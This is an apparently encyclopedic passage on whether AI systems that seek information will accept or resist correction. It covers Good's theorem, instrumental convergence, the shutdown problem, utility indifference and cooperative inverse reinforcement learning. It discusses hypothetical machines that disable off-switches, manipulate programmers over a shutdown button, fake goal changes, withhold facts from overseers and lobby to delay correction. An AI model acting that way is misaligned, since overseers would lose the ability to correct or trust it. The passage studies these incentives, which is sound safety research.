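# Whether AI systems that seek information and human input will resist correction

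## The question and the value of information

AI safety researchers disagree about whether an AI system that seeks information will resist correction. A system is corrected when the people responsible for it stop it, change it or overrule it. The question arises because a system that must learn in order to reach its goal has a reason to gather information, and people are one source. They can tell it facts about the world, and they can tell it what they want from it, which is hard to find out any other way. Some researchers conclude that such a system will accept correction because a correction gives it information. Others conclude that it will resist whenever a shutdown would stop it from learning more, or whenever it can learn the same things in another way.

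The two sides share most of an argument:

1. A system has a goal, and it chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. It is uncertain about facts that bear on the goal.
3. With less uncertainty it could choose better, so it has a reason to learn before it acts.
4. It can learn from experiments, and it can learn from people, by asking them or by watching what they do.
5. So it will accept correction from those people, since correction teaches it something. Or, in the rival version, it will resist correction, since correction can stop it from learning and from reaching the goal.

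Only the last step is in dispute. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes why a machine might accept being shut down and why it might resist. A machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences, but is unsure what they are, can learn from a shutdown, because if people try to switch it off, it was probably about to do something they did not want. But a machine with a fixed goal can often achieve it only if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to disable the switch.

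### The terms

A system pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only because it helps with something else. The online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a shopper who picks up the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the shopper hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, there is no longer a reason to take the keys. For most of the systems in this dispute, knowledge is an instrumental goal, as the keys are for the shopper. The exception is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose final goal is to gain information, like a person who reads encyclopedias for pleasure.

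An *instrumental pressure* is a system's reason to do something that serves its goal, whether or not its designers intended it to have that reason. A driver who is late for a train has such a reason to speed. The risk of a fine may stop him, but he still has the reason, and he may act on it on a road without cameras. In *Instrumental pressure*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a machine that values each paperclip at 1 and could make 1,000 of them out of one human being. Its designers add a penalty of 1,000,000 for killing. The machine now leaves people alone, because killing one nets −999,000. But it still values the paperclips, so a plan that obtained even 900 of them without anything that counts as killing would score higher than leaving the person alone. An argument that some goal creates pressure to resist correction therefore implies that resistance will look attractive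 to the system wherever the safeguards leave a gap, not that the system will resist.

A *corrigible* system does not hinder correction and does not manipulate the people who carry it out. When a head chef tells a cook to throw out a sauce and start again, the cook is corrigible if he does it, even if he says that the sauce was fine. He is not corrigible if he hides the pan or lies about what went into it. *Deference* is narrower. A system defers when it proposes an action and lets a person's approval or refusal settle the matter, as a secretary does who drafts a letter and posts it only after the manager has signed. (The off-switch game, a model from 2017, gives a machine exactly this choice alongside acting at once or switching itself off.)

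In decision theory, *expected utility* is the average value of the possible outcomes, judged by the agent's goal and weighted by their probabilities. The *value of information* is the rise in an agent's expected utility when it can learn something before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells a 1931 example from Hosiasson, a Polish logician. A photographer must decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. He weighs what he gains if it is fine and what he loses if it rains, each by its probability, and compares the result with staying at home. The value of a reliable forecast is the amount it would add to his expected utility if he could get it before buying the ticket.

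An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing new evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. Another of Hosiasson's examples illustrates this. The prior probability that a card from a full pack is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. If the agent then sees a mark on the back of the card, and knows that only one in five marked cards is a jack, queen or king, the posterior probability is 1/5.

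### What a test is worth

Suppose a system can take an action that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and declining has a value of 0, so without more information the system acts.

If the AI can first run a free, perfect test, it acts only in the 60% of cases where acting gains 100. It gets nothing in the other cases, so its expected value is 60.

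A test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the action would be beneficial, gives a favourable result in 56% of cases: 48% where the action would be beneficial and 8% where it would not. After an unfavourable result, the chance that the action would be beneficial is only 12 in 44, about 27%, so the system declines to act and gets nothing. It acts only after a favourable result, so its overall expected value is 48 − 8 = 40, twice what it was without the test.

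With a test that is right 60% of the time, acting on favourable results has an expected value of 36 − 16 = 20. An unfavourable result lowers the chance of a payoff from 60% to 50%, where acting and declining are both worth 0. The expected value is still 20, so the test is worth nothing, even though its result changes the system's beliefs.

Information is worth something only if it could change the choice. In this example 60% is the threshold, and each further point of reliability adds 1 to the prospect. A test slightly worse than 60% still carries evidence, but the system would act whatever the result. (A test that was right only 20% of the time would be as good as the 80% one, because the system could do the opposite of what it indicated.)

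The same calculation applies when the information comes from a person instead of a test, even if that person isn't especially trustworthy. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow work through a similar case, in which a bettor can hear a free tip before she decides whether to back a racehorse. Even if the tipster is a poor forecaster, hearing the tip cannot lower her expected winnings as long as she has some estimate of how often his forecasts come true, because she can always ignore it.

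### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the pattern is general: an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years before. On one view, a probability is a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. The claim that a horse called Eclipse will win then has one probability given that the champion jockey is riding and another given everything there is to know about the race, and both are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should bet by the second rather than the first. Good's answer, as Torsell reconstructs it, was that an agent who looks at the extra evidence before choosing expects to do at least as well, by its own standards, as it would by choosing without it.

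The proof takes a few lines. For each possible result *e* of a test and each available act *a*, let g(*e*, *a*) be the probability of *e* multiplied by the expected utility of *a* given *e*. An agent that chooses now must take one act for all results, so it adds up g over the results for each act and picks the act with the largest total. An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result separately, and its prospect is the sum of those bests. The sum of the largest values can never be smaller than the largest of the sums:

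Σₑ maxₐ g(*e*, *a*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(*e*, *a*)

The right-hand side is the prospect of choosing now, and the left-hand side is the prospect of looking first. With the 80% test, acting contributes 40 after a favourable result and −20 after an unfavourable one, while declining contributes 0 after either. Choosing now means taking the same act whatever the result, which gives 40 − 20 = 20 at best, while looking first allows the best act for each result, which gives 40 + 0 = 40.

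Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes. A government that can set a different tax regime in each state can do at least as well, by its own measure of the national total, as one that must impose a single regime everywhere, because it can still choose the same regime for every state.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that a test with two results brings no gain if both results lead to the same act or if the agent is already certain how the test will come out. Otherwise the gain is positive. Ahmed and Salow stress that this is only a gain in expectation. A tip can mislead, and an agent that listened can end up worse off than one that didn't.

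Several people reached versions of this result before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched one in a manuscript of the 1920s that Skyrms found at Cambridge in 1986, Hosiasson published one in 1931, and David Blackwell and L. J. Savage proved similar results in 1951 and 1954. Ramsey's manuscript includes a graph, which Skyrms reproduces, and the same kind of graph shows why the 60% test is worthless. The horizontal axis is the probability that the action would turn out well, and the height of the line is the value of the best available choice. In the test example, the line is flat at 0 up to a probability of 50% and rises in a straight line from there. A test replaces the prior of 60% with one of two posteriors that average out to 60%. The 80% test moves it to 86% or 27%, on either side of the bend, so the average value at those two points is higher than the line at 60%. The 60% test moves it to 69%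 or 50%, which are both on the same straight stretch, so the average value equals the height of the line at 60%.

### The conditions

The theorem has conditions, and Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that its conclusion is "clearly false" without them. According to the philosopher Wheeler, the usual reply is that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning. But only some of the conditions concern costs.

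Information is guaranteed to be worth seeking only if learning costs nothing, and Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities among the costs. The 80% test raises the system's expected value by 20, so the system should skip it if it costs 25. Human input is seldom free in this sense, because someone has to read the question and think about it while the system waits.

Learning also has to leave the agent's options and goals unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. Costello lights the match early to check that it is dry, so he can no longer use it when he needs it.

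A person's veto also breaks this condition, and this bears directly on the disputed step. Neth points out that deferring differs from learning something and then choosing, because a system that defers gives up the option of hearing a refusal and going ahead anyway. Suppose a human adviser replaces the test. If the system takes her to be right 80% of the time, it would follow her advice anyway, so its prospect is 40 whether or not it binds itself to obey. If it takes her to be right 55% of the time, it would act whatever she answered, so listening leaves its prospect at 20. Obeying her would lower the prospect to 15, which is worse than not asking. Good's theorem applies to listening, but concluding that the system would also obey requires a further premise about how reliable it takes people to be and how much it stands to lose when they are wrong.

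The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act that is best by its new probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is the proportion of cases with the observed result in which the hypothesis is true. The 80% test gives a favourable result in 56 cases out of 100, and the action would turn out well in 48 of those, so the new probability that it will turn out well is 48/56. Skyrms gives two examples of agents that fail the condition. A prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to want the observation. Neither does a compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the worst act available. Even a small doubt about its own future updating can sometimes make it rational for an agent to refuse free information.

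Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, shows that the theorem holds even when an observation only shifts some probabilities and does not make the agent certain of anything. A glimpse in bad light or an ambiguous remark can have this effect. It is enough that the agent trusts the coming change as a case of learning. For example, on the supposition that it will end up 70% confident of some claim, its current confidence in that claim should be 70%. Much of what people tell machines is vague in this way.

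### How a system ranks experiments

Good's theorem is about whether to take a single free observation. A system that gathers information can usually make only some of the many observations available to it, and it may have to choose among them before it knows what decision they will inform. The standard method for choosing comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he took a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions.

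The measure rests on *entropy*, a number for how uncertain a set of probabilities leaves an agent. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely possibilities have 3 bits, and a settled matter has none. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

expected information gain = H(prior) − average of H(posterior) over the possible results

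*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system can use this. The system needs a prior over whatever it is trying to learn and a model of how the results of each experiment would depend on the truth. Before running any experiment, it simulates the possible results of each candidate, calculates how far the entropy would fall from prior to posterior after each result, and averages these reductions, weighted by the probability of each result. It runs the experiment with the highest average, updates on the actual result, and ranks the candidates again with the posterior as the new prior. This usually works better than fixing the whole series of experiments in advance, because each choice can draw on earlier results.

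The expected information gain also equals the agent's uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the agent already knew the truth. An unpredictable result is therefore not necessarily informative. If a person replies at random, for example, the expected information gain is zero, because knowing the truth would not make the reply any easier to predict.

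The three tests from the earlier example show how information gain and value come apart:

| Reliability of the test | Prospect with the test | Value of information | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 0.97 bits |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 0.27 bits |
| 60% | 20 | 0 | 0.03 bits |

Both measures put the tests in the same order, but they differ on whether the last one, the 60% test, has any value. A system that learns only in order to decide would have no reason to run it, while a system that ranks experiments by information gain would still run it if no better test were available.

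Expected information gain equals the value of information in the special case where an experimenter's payoff is the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to the truth. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives this result on the way to its own method. Lindley's original case for expected information gain did not rest on decision theory, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes, but José Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. An agent with this logarithmic payoff cares only about accurate beliefs, which makes it close to a knowledge-seeking agent.

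Language models can learn to follow this criterion. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained two small models on Twenty Questions, a game in which every question is an experiment with two possible results, yes and no. If eight animals are equally likely, a question that splits them into two groups of four gains one bit of information, while a question that singles out one animal gains about 0.54 bits on average. The model being trained asked the questions, and a second model, which knew the hidden answer, replied. The researchers used the questioner's own list of candidates to compute the expected information gain of each question. The reward combined this gain with a bonus for a correct guess and a penalty for each further question. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, more than doubled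 its success rate, while the larger improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The smaller model also got better at seeking information in a medical diagnosis task that it had not seen in training.

These are modest models and a simple game, so the results are limited evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The training is more informative, because in early trials the model rarely made a specific guess, and Hartmann and colleagues had to train it first without the information reward to get it to do so. They treat asking informative questions and recognising when enough is known as separate skills, and the information reward alone does not measure whether the questions lead to success.

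The ranking is also only as good as the model used to produce it. Rainforth and colleagues consider this dependence arguably unavoidable, since the system is reasoning about data it does not yet have. A player of Twenty Questions who has never heard of the axolotl cannot arrive at it, however well his questions divide the animals he does know. This is an example of *misspecification*, a flaw in the assumptions that prevents any evidence from leading to the right answer.

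The system ranks a question to a person as it ranks any other experiment, by how much it expects to learn. To estimate this, it needs a model of how her answers depend on the truth. The question ranks high when the system cannot predict her answer and believes that the answer depends on what it is trying to find out. Once it can predict her answer, the expected gain from asking is zero, whatever authority she has over the system.

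## Why a goal-directed machine was expected to seek knowledge, 2001 to 2014

The idea that a machine should treat people's statements as evidence about its own goal is older than the formal models of it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a machine whose only final goal is "Friendliness", his word for helping people and not harming them. It values everything else, including learning and self-improvement, only as far as it predicts they will lead to Friendliness.

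A young machine may fail to see such a link, and then its programmers can tell it. Yudkowsky's example is curiosity. The machine starts out only 10% confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. A programmer types that it does, and the machine's confidence rises to 99.9%. The jump is so large because of what the machine assumes about her. If curiosity does lead to discoveries, it expects her to say so 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, only once in 10,000 times. So out of 100,000 possible cases, she makes the statement in 9,000 where it is true and in 9 where it is false. Even silence is evidence. The machine expects programmers to point out useful habits, so if she says nothing, its confidence drops from 10% to just under 5%. (Yudkowsky admits that he pulled the numbers out of a hat.)

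The same calculation applies to the goal itself. Suppose the machine is 90% confident that some plan is Friendly, and a programmer tells it the plan is not. Its confidence that the plan is unfriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%, so it has a strong reason to drop the plan.

### A goal held as an approximation

This only works if the machine can be wrong about its goal. Yudkowsky contrasts such a machine with one that has three final goals and regards them as correct by definition. If its programmers propose to delete one goal, the machine predicts that its future version will achieve only the other two, so it blocks the deletion. He allows that a machine facing destruction unless it changes its goals may prefer to change them, although it would do even better to fake the change.

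In his alternative, the machine treats its description of Friendliness as its best guess so far about something outside itself. A correction from the programmers may make the description more accurate, so the machine has no reason to defend the old version.

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the machine's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. Yudkowsky multiplies the two and gives the plan an 81% chance of being Friendly. For most decisions the doubt about the description makes no difference, because it lowers the score of every plan alike. It matters when a plan would cut the machine off from further information about Friendliness, because that information could have helped the machine reduce the 10% chance that the description is wrong. The machine can also estimate how much asking a question would help before it knows the answer.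 In Yudkowsky's example, a machine choosing between two readings of its goal picks the right one 90% of the time if it asks its programmers and 50% of the time if it doesn't. This applies the reasoning of Good's theorem to an agent's uncertainty about its own goal.

A machine with a reason to protect its access to information about its goal also has a reason to keep running, because it learns nothing while it is off.

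A machine may also accept correction without asking for it in time. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined conversations, a programmer tells a machine to love its mother and father, and it concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It revises its goal when he objects, but by then it has already transformed the American Midwest. In the next version, the machine weighs a ten-second delay against the enormous damage it could do if it had misunderstood, and it checks with him first because the information is worth the wait.

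Yudkowsky imagined a machine whose final goal is for its programmers to be satisfied with its goals. The machine plans to rewire the programmer's brain to make him as satisfied as possible. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted a machine's acceptance of changes to follow from its uncertainty about the goal, without a separate goal of letting programmers make changes. He also warned that a number that rises and falls when certain signals arrive is not a probability just because the designers call it one. A machine built that way may end up pursuing the signals.

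Even real uncertainty helps only as long as the machine trusts its programmers, and a young machine trusts them because they tell it that their statements are reliable. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity but points out that it limits how far the trust can go. If the machine reads about human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers overstate everything, it can never be more than 99.8% confident in any of their statements. If they claim 99% confidence for a hundred statements and only 95 turn out to be true, it will start to read their "99%" as 95%. Honest mistakes like these do limited harm, but a deliberate lie about something basic could discredit almost everything the programmers have said, including their assurance that they can be trusted. A machine that accepts correction because correction is evidence would then lose its reason to accept it.

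### Knowledge for the sake of any goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a more general argument that applies even when a system's goal does not concern people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. He argued that these systems will model and improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals from interference, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

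Several items on this list require knowledge, though it is not listed separately. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained that a system which finds a way to learn faster will perform better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for one. A careless change to itself could do equally lasting damage, because a small change to its goals would misdirect everything it did afterwards. Before changing anything, the system therefore has a reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are, because its programmers may have buried them in a complicated algorithm.

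Like Yudkowsky's machine, this system has something to learn about its own goals. But it can learn this by inspecting itself, without asking anyone, and once it has, it has a reason to protect those goals from change.

Omohundro's standard example is a robot that values only winning chess games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes how the robot would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire chess tutors. Omohundro expects such systems in general to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". He also expects the robot to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If the roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently. It would also resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

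The robot could, without inconsistency, pay the tutor for chess lessons and still resist her if she were also the roboticist trying to unplug it. Her lessons contain information about how to win at chess, but her attempt to unplug the robot contains none, except perhaps about how to stop her. This is a counterexample to the simplest form of the optimistic argument, in which a system that wants human input will accept human correction. That argument requires a correction to carry information about the system's own goal, and for the chess robot it does not.

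Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the observation into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, Bostrom's main categories are self-preservation, protecting one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops them further. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. He notes that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

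Bostrom's argument about protecting goals applies only to final goals. New information will routinely change an agent's instrumental goals, as it did for the shopper who heard about the earthquake, but an agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to achieve them. In his account, then, a machine can be very eager to learn and still resist any change to its final goals. He observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Yudkowsky wanted his machine to be similarly uncertain about its final goals.

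Later summaries differ on whether they list knowledge as a separate instrumental goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-improvement, preservation of the agent and its goals, and acquisition of resources, but does not list knowledge. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, includes learning about the world, scientific investigation, and a phase of exploring designs before settling on one. The difference matters little, because an agent has to learn things to improve itself or find resources.

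The Arbital entry better explains the limits of the claim. Humans evolved curiosity as a desire in its own right because learning tended to be useful. A paperclip machine without that desire stops learning once using its resources another way would produce more paperclips. Similarly, a chess program usually seems to protect its pawns, but it will give one up whenever that makes checkmate more likely.

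A strategy also has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A traveller could pay $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco, but if someone else sells one for $400, the expensive ticket is not part of a good plan. Similarly, if a machine can learn something from records or an experiment using fewer resources than it would take to ask people, it has no instrumental reason to ask. The general argument shows that a machine has a reason to learn, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine will learn from people.

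### Why people come into it

One reason for a machine to seek information from people is that they know things about their own wishes that are hard to find out elsewhere. This makes them a special source of information only if the machine's goal refers to those wishes. Yudkowsky's machine cannot tell whether a plan is Friendly without knowing what the people affected by the plan care about. The chess robot's goal doesn't refer to anyone's wishes, so it can win every game without finding out whether anybody enjoys playing against it.

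People also affect the outcome, so a machine with any other goal may still have a reason to study them. Chess players try to guess an opponent's next move, and a buyer would like to know the lowest price a seller will accept. A machine could likewise learn a great deal about what people want without coming to want it too. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a paperclip machine that understood human wishes perfectly would still make paperclips, and its understanding would help it anticipate anyone who objected.

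People also control the machine. If the roboticist plans to switch off the chess robot on Friday, it would be very useful for the robot to know that and to know what would change her mind. Control also gives the machine a reason to limit what people learn. Arbital's list of expected problems includes a machine that tries to keep its programmers from learning facts that would lead them to modify its goals. So a machine with a fixed goal could be as keen to withhold information from the people in charge of it as to get information from them.

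A machine's interest in control sometimes gives it a reason to accept a change to its goals. Bostrom describes an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, because nobody would otherwise make a deal with it. Omohundro expects that a system that has become very poor might accept payment to alter its goals. In both cases the agent accepts the change because it gets something in return, not because it has learned anything new about what it should have been doing. It is willing to change only while the bargain benefits it.

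### What a shutdown costs a machine that is about to learn

These arguments give a machine a reason to learn and a reason to keep running, and the two reasons interact. The following illustrative numbers are this reference's own and extend the test example from the previous section.

In that example, an action gains 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 100, so the expected value for a machine without a test is 20. If people switch the machine off before it chooses, and nobody acts in its place, the value is 0. The shutdown therefore reduces the expected value by 20, measured by the machine's own goal. If the machine is about to see the result of the free, perfect test, the expected value is 60, and the same shutdown reduces it by 60. The goal and the people at the switch are the same in both cases, so the additional 40 is the value of the information that the shutdown would stop the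 machine from using.

This can change what the machine does. Suppose it would lose 30 by disabling the switch, through effort or the risk of a penalty. Without the test, it would let people switch it off, because it would lose only 20 from a shutdown. With the test still to come, it would disable the switch, because a shutdown would lose it more than 30. The worthless 60% test doesn't change its choice, because it would still lose only 20 from a shutdown.

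How much the machine loses from a shutdown also depends on the timing. If people shut it down once it has seen the result of the perfect test, it loses 100 after a favourable result and nothing after an unfavourable one. If they only pause it, and the test and the action are both still available when they restart it, it loses no more than the value lost through the delay.

So far, stopping the machine has meant that nobody takes the action. Suppose instead that stopping it hands the choice to people who already know whether the action would turn out well and who judge the outcome by the machine's goal. They will act in the 60% of cases where acting gains 100, and in no others, so the expected value after a shutdown is also 60. The machine that was waiting for the perfect test loses nothing by being shut down, while a machine without a test gains 40 and so has a reason to press the switch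 itself.

| Test the machine is about to see | Expected value if it keeps running | Change if people stop it and nobody acts | Change if people who know the answer take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −20 | +40 |
| 80% reliable | 40 | −40 | +20 |
| Perfect | 60 | −60 | 0 |

The people don't need to be certain of the answer. If they judge correctly 80% of the time, their decision is worth 40 to the machine. A machine without a test still gains 20 by handing the decision to them, but one that expects a perfect test loses 20 by doing so. The machine could therefore have a reason to hand over the decision today and a reason to resist next month, when a better test is available, even though the people are just as competent as before.

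The chess robot belongs in the third column because the person who unplugs it will not win chess games in its place. Yudkowsky's machine belongs in the fourth, as long as it believes that its programmers know what Friendliness is and act on what they know. If it begins to doubt this, its expected loss moves towards the figure in the third column, or beyond it if the machine expects them to do harm.

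### Biases and guarantees

The convergence thesis predicts a machine's behaviour from very little information about its goal, a step that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has criticised. According to Clark, Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are picked at random, and finds that they bias its choices in certain directions but guarantee nothing. He also disputes how strong the biases are, and argues that they depend on how one specifies the range of possible desires. He finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards choices that leave more choices open later, but none towards self-preservation. He concludes that nobody should give better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival.

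This is less surprising than it sounds if we don't assume that the machine must be running to achieve its goal, because a goal picked at random may be achieved just as well with the machine off.

The bias towards keeping choices open matters most for a machine that will learn, because it can use what it learns only if it still has a choice to make. Clark also cites a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which people can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. "Most" refers to a count of possible goals, as Clark stresses, so the theorem does not show what any particular machine will do.

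In an August 2026 preprint, Clark replies to Gallow that the case for resistance does not need randomly chosen goals. If a goal takes time to achieve and needs the machine to keep running, shutting the machine down early leaves the goal less fully achieved. This follows from the goal itself, however common or rare such goals are. Clark concedes that the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it does not predict what the machine will do.

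The reply seems right for the machines people are likely to build, since these will be meant to carry out tasks, and most tasks require the machine to be switched on. It doesn't support the broader claim that nearly any goal would lead to resistance, or answer Gallow's doubts about how strong the biases are.

Clark's argument also does not cover Yudkowsky's machine of 2001. It applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled and believe that a human override would neither give them evidence about the goal nor correct their own errors. Clark accepts that an agent that is really uncertain about its goal can prefer to defer if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people who overrule it are rational enough.

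## Deference derived from wanting human input, 2015 to 2017

Early formal work on correction concentrated on the crudest form of it, switching the machine off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build a machine that has no reason to resist shutdown, whatever its goal, which they called the *shutdown problem*. Yudkowsky, a co-author, had earlier had the idea of a machine that accepts correction because it is unsure of its goal. The group set that idea aside and tried to make the machine indifferent to being switched off. Researchers at Berkeley soon returned to uncertainty about the goal and produced the best-known formal argument that a machine which wants human input will accept correction.

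### The shutdown problem

In the model, the machine acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. The programmers have a normal goal for the machine, which they know may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal, which rewards it for stopping safely. They want to combine the two so that the machine:

1. shuts down if they press the button,
2. has no reason to stop them from pressing it,
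3. has no reason to press it itself or to get them to press it,
4. builds other machines only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The obvious combination is to score the machine by its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. The fixed score is hard to choose. Suppose the machine can score 60 by its normal goal if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If shutting down scores 10, the machine's expected score is 35. Suppose it could also cut the chance of a press to 10% by persuading the programmers not to press, with effort that would lower its normal score from 60 to 55. Its expected score would then be 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 10 = 50.5, so it would persuade them. If shutting down scores 90, its expected score is 75 by default, but 86.5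 if it puts the same effort into alarming the programmers until the chance of a press rises to 90%. Soares and colleagues point out that such a machine might do harm on purpose to make people press the button. With these figures, the machine would gain nothing from either kind of manipulation if the shutdown score were between about 49 and 61. The less effort manipulation takes, the closer the shutdown score has to be to 60.

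They also did not think that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would help. Like the paperclip machine with its penalty for killing, the machine would still have a reason to look for gaps in the penalties, and they considered that search dangerous even if it found nothing. They compared adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster to stop it from burning the bread.

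### Indifference and what it does to learning

A payment that is right today may be wrong tomorrow. If the machine wins a lottery, it suddenly has much more to lose from a shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted *utility indifference*, a technique devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes his original version as the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem. The machine adds a correction to its shutdown score and recalculates it as circumstances change:

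correction = (value it expects by the normal goal if nobody presses) − (value it expects by the shutdown goal if somebody presses)

A shutdown is then always worth exactly as much to the machine as carrying on. It shuts down when people press the button, but it won't give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely. Until then it pursues its normal goal as if nobody would ever press the button.

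That certainty has bad effects. If the machine is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it will put no effort into making the machinery obey shutdown commands, because it plans as if no such command will come. It may also try to "manage the news". Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the machine only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the machine values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. The same reasoning could lead it to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they fail.

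Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that the building-site failure comes partly from modelling the goal as something outside the world that nothing can damage. Holtman put the goal inside the world, where the machine can lose it, and revised the correction. In his example, a machine runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After some deliberation, people will press a button that makes each further petrol car worth −2. Each step of delay lets the machine build ten petrol cars instead of ten electric ones, a gain of 10, while spending part of a step on lobbying means building only one fewer petrol car. Without the correction, the machine lobbied for a later press in every simulation where it had any influence over the timing, but it never lobbied once the correction was added.

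Holtman claims that his full design meets all five requirements, as long as the world contains nothing strong enough to break the safeguards. He also acknowledges that his later work describes a machine that meets all five and is still less corrigible than its designers would want.

In an online discussion of the paper, he described a side effect of this approach. If the factory machine notices that people may be planning to press the button, it has no reason to investigate the values or worries behind the plan, unless its normal goal happens to give it one, because it loses nothing if they press it. It also has no reason to study people in order to lobby them, which is an advantage. But he thought the approach could be seen as the opposite of learning.

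Indifference does not support the claim that a machine will accept correction because correction is informative. An indifferent machine accepts a shutdown because the shutdown does not affect its score. If people shut it down because it has misunderstood them, it has no reason to find out what it misunderstood.

Soares and colleagues considered a machine that is uncertain about its goal, and they doubted that the uncertainty would make it accept correction. In their example, the machine aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction and has to find out what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The machine tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists when the programmers try to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about what produces satisfaction, but not about whether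 satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

### A goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the robot uncertain about a person's preferences. The two play a game with a shared score, which measures how well things go by those preferences. The person knows her preferences, while the robot has only a prior over what they might be, which it updates as it watches what she does. Such a model is called an *assistance game*.

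Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone wants from how they behave, usually assuming that they do the task as efficiently as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee should adopt the goal of getting her what she wants, rather than wanting coffee itself. Second, making coffee efficiently while the robot silently watches is a poor way to teach it. She might teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is, while the robot asks about a button with a steam symbol.

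The shared score gives the robot a reason to ask or watch, so the designers don't have to give it a separate goal of learning. In the paper's example, Alice needs office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. Alice can make two items herself, and then the robot can make either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

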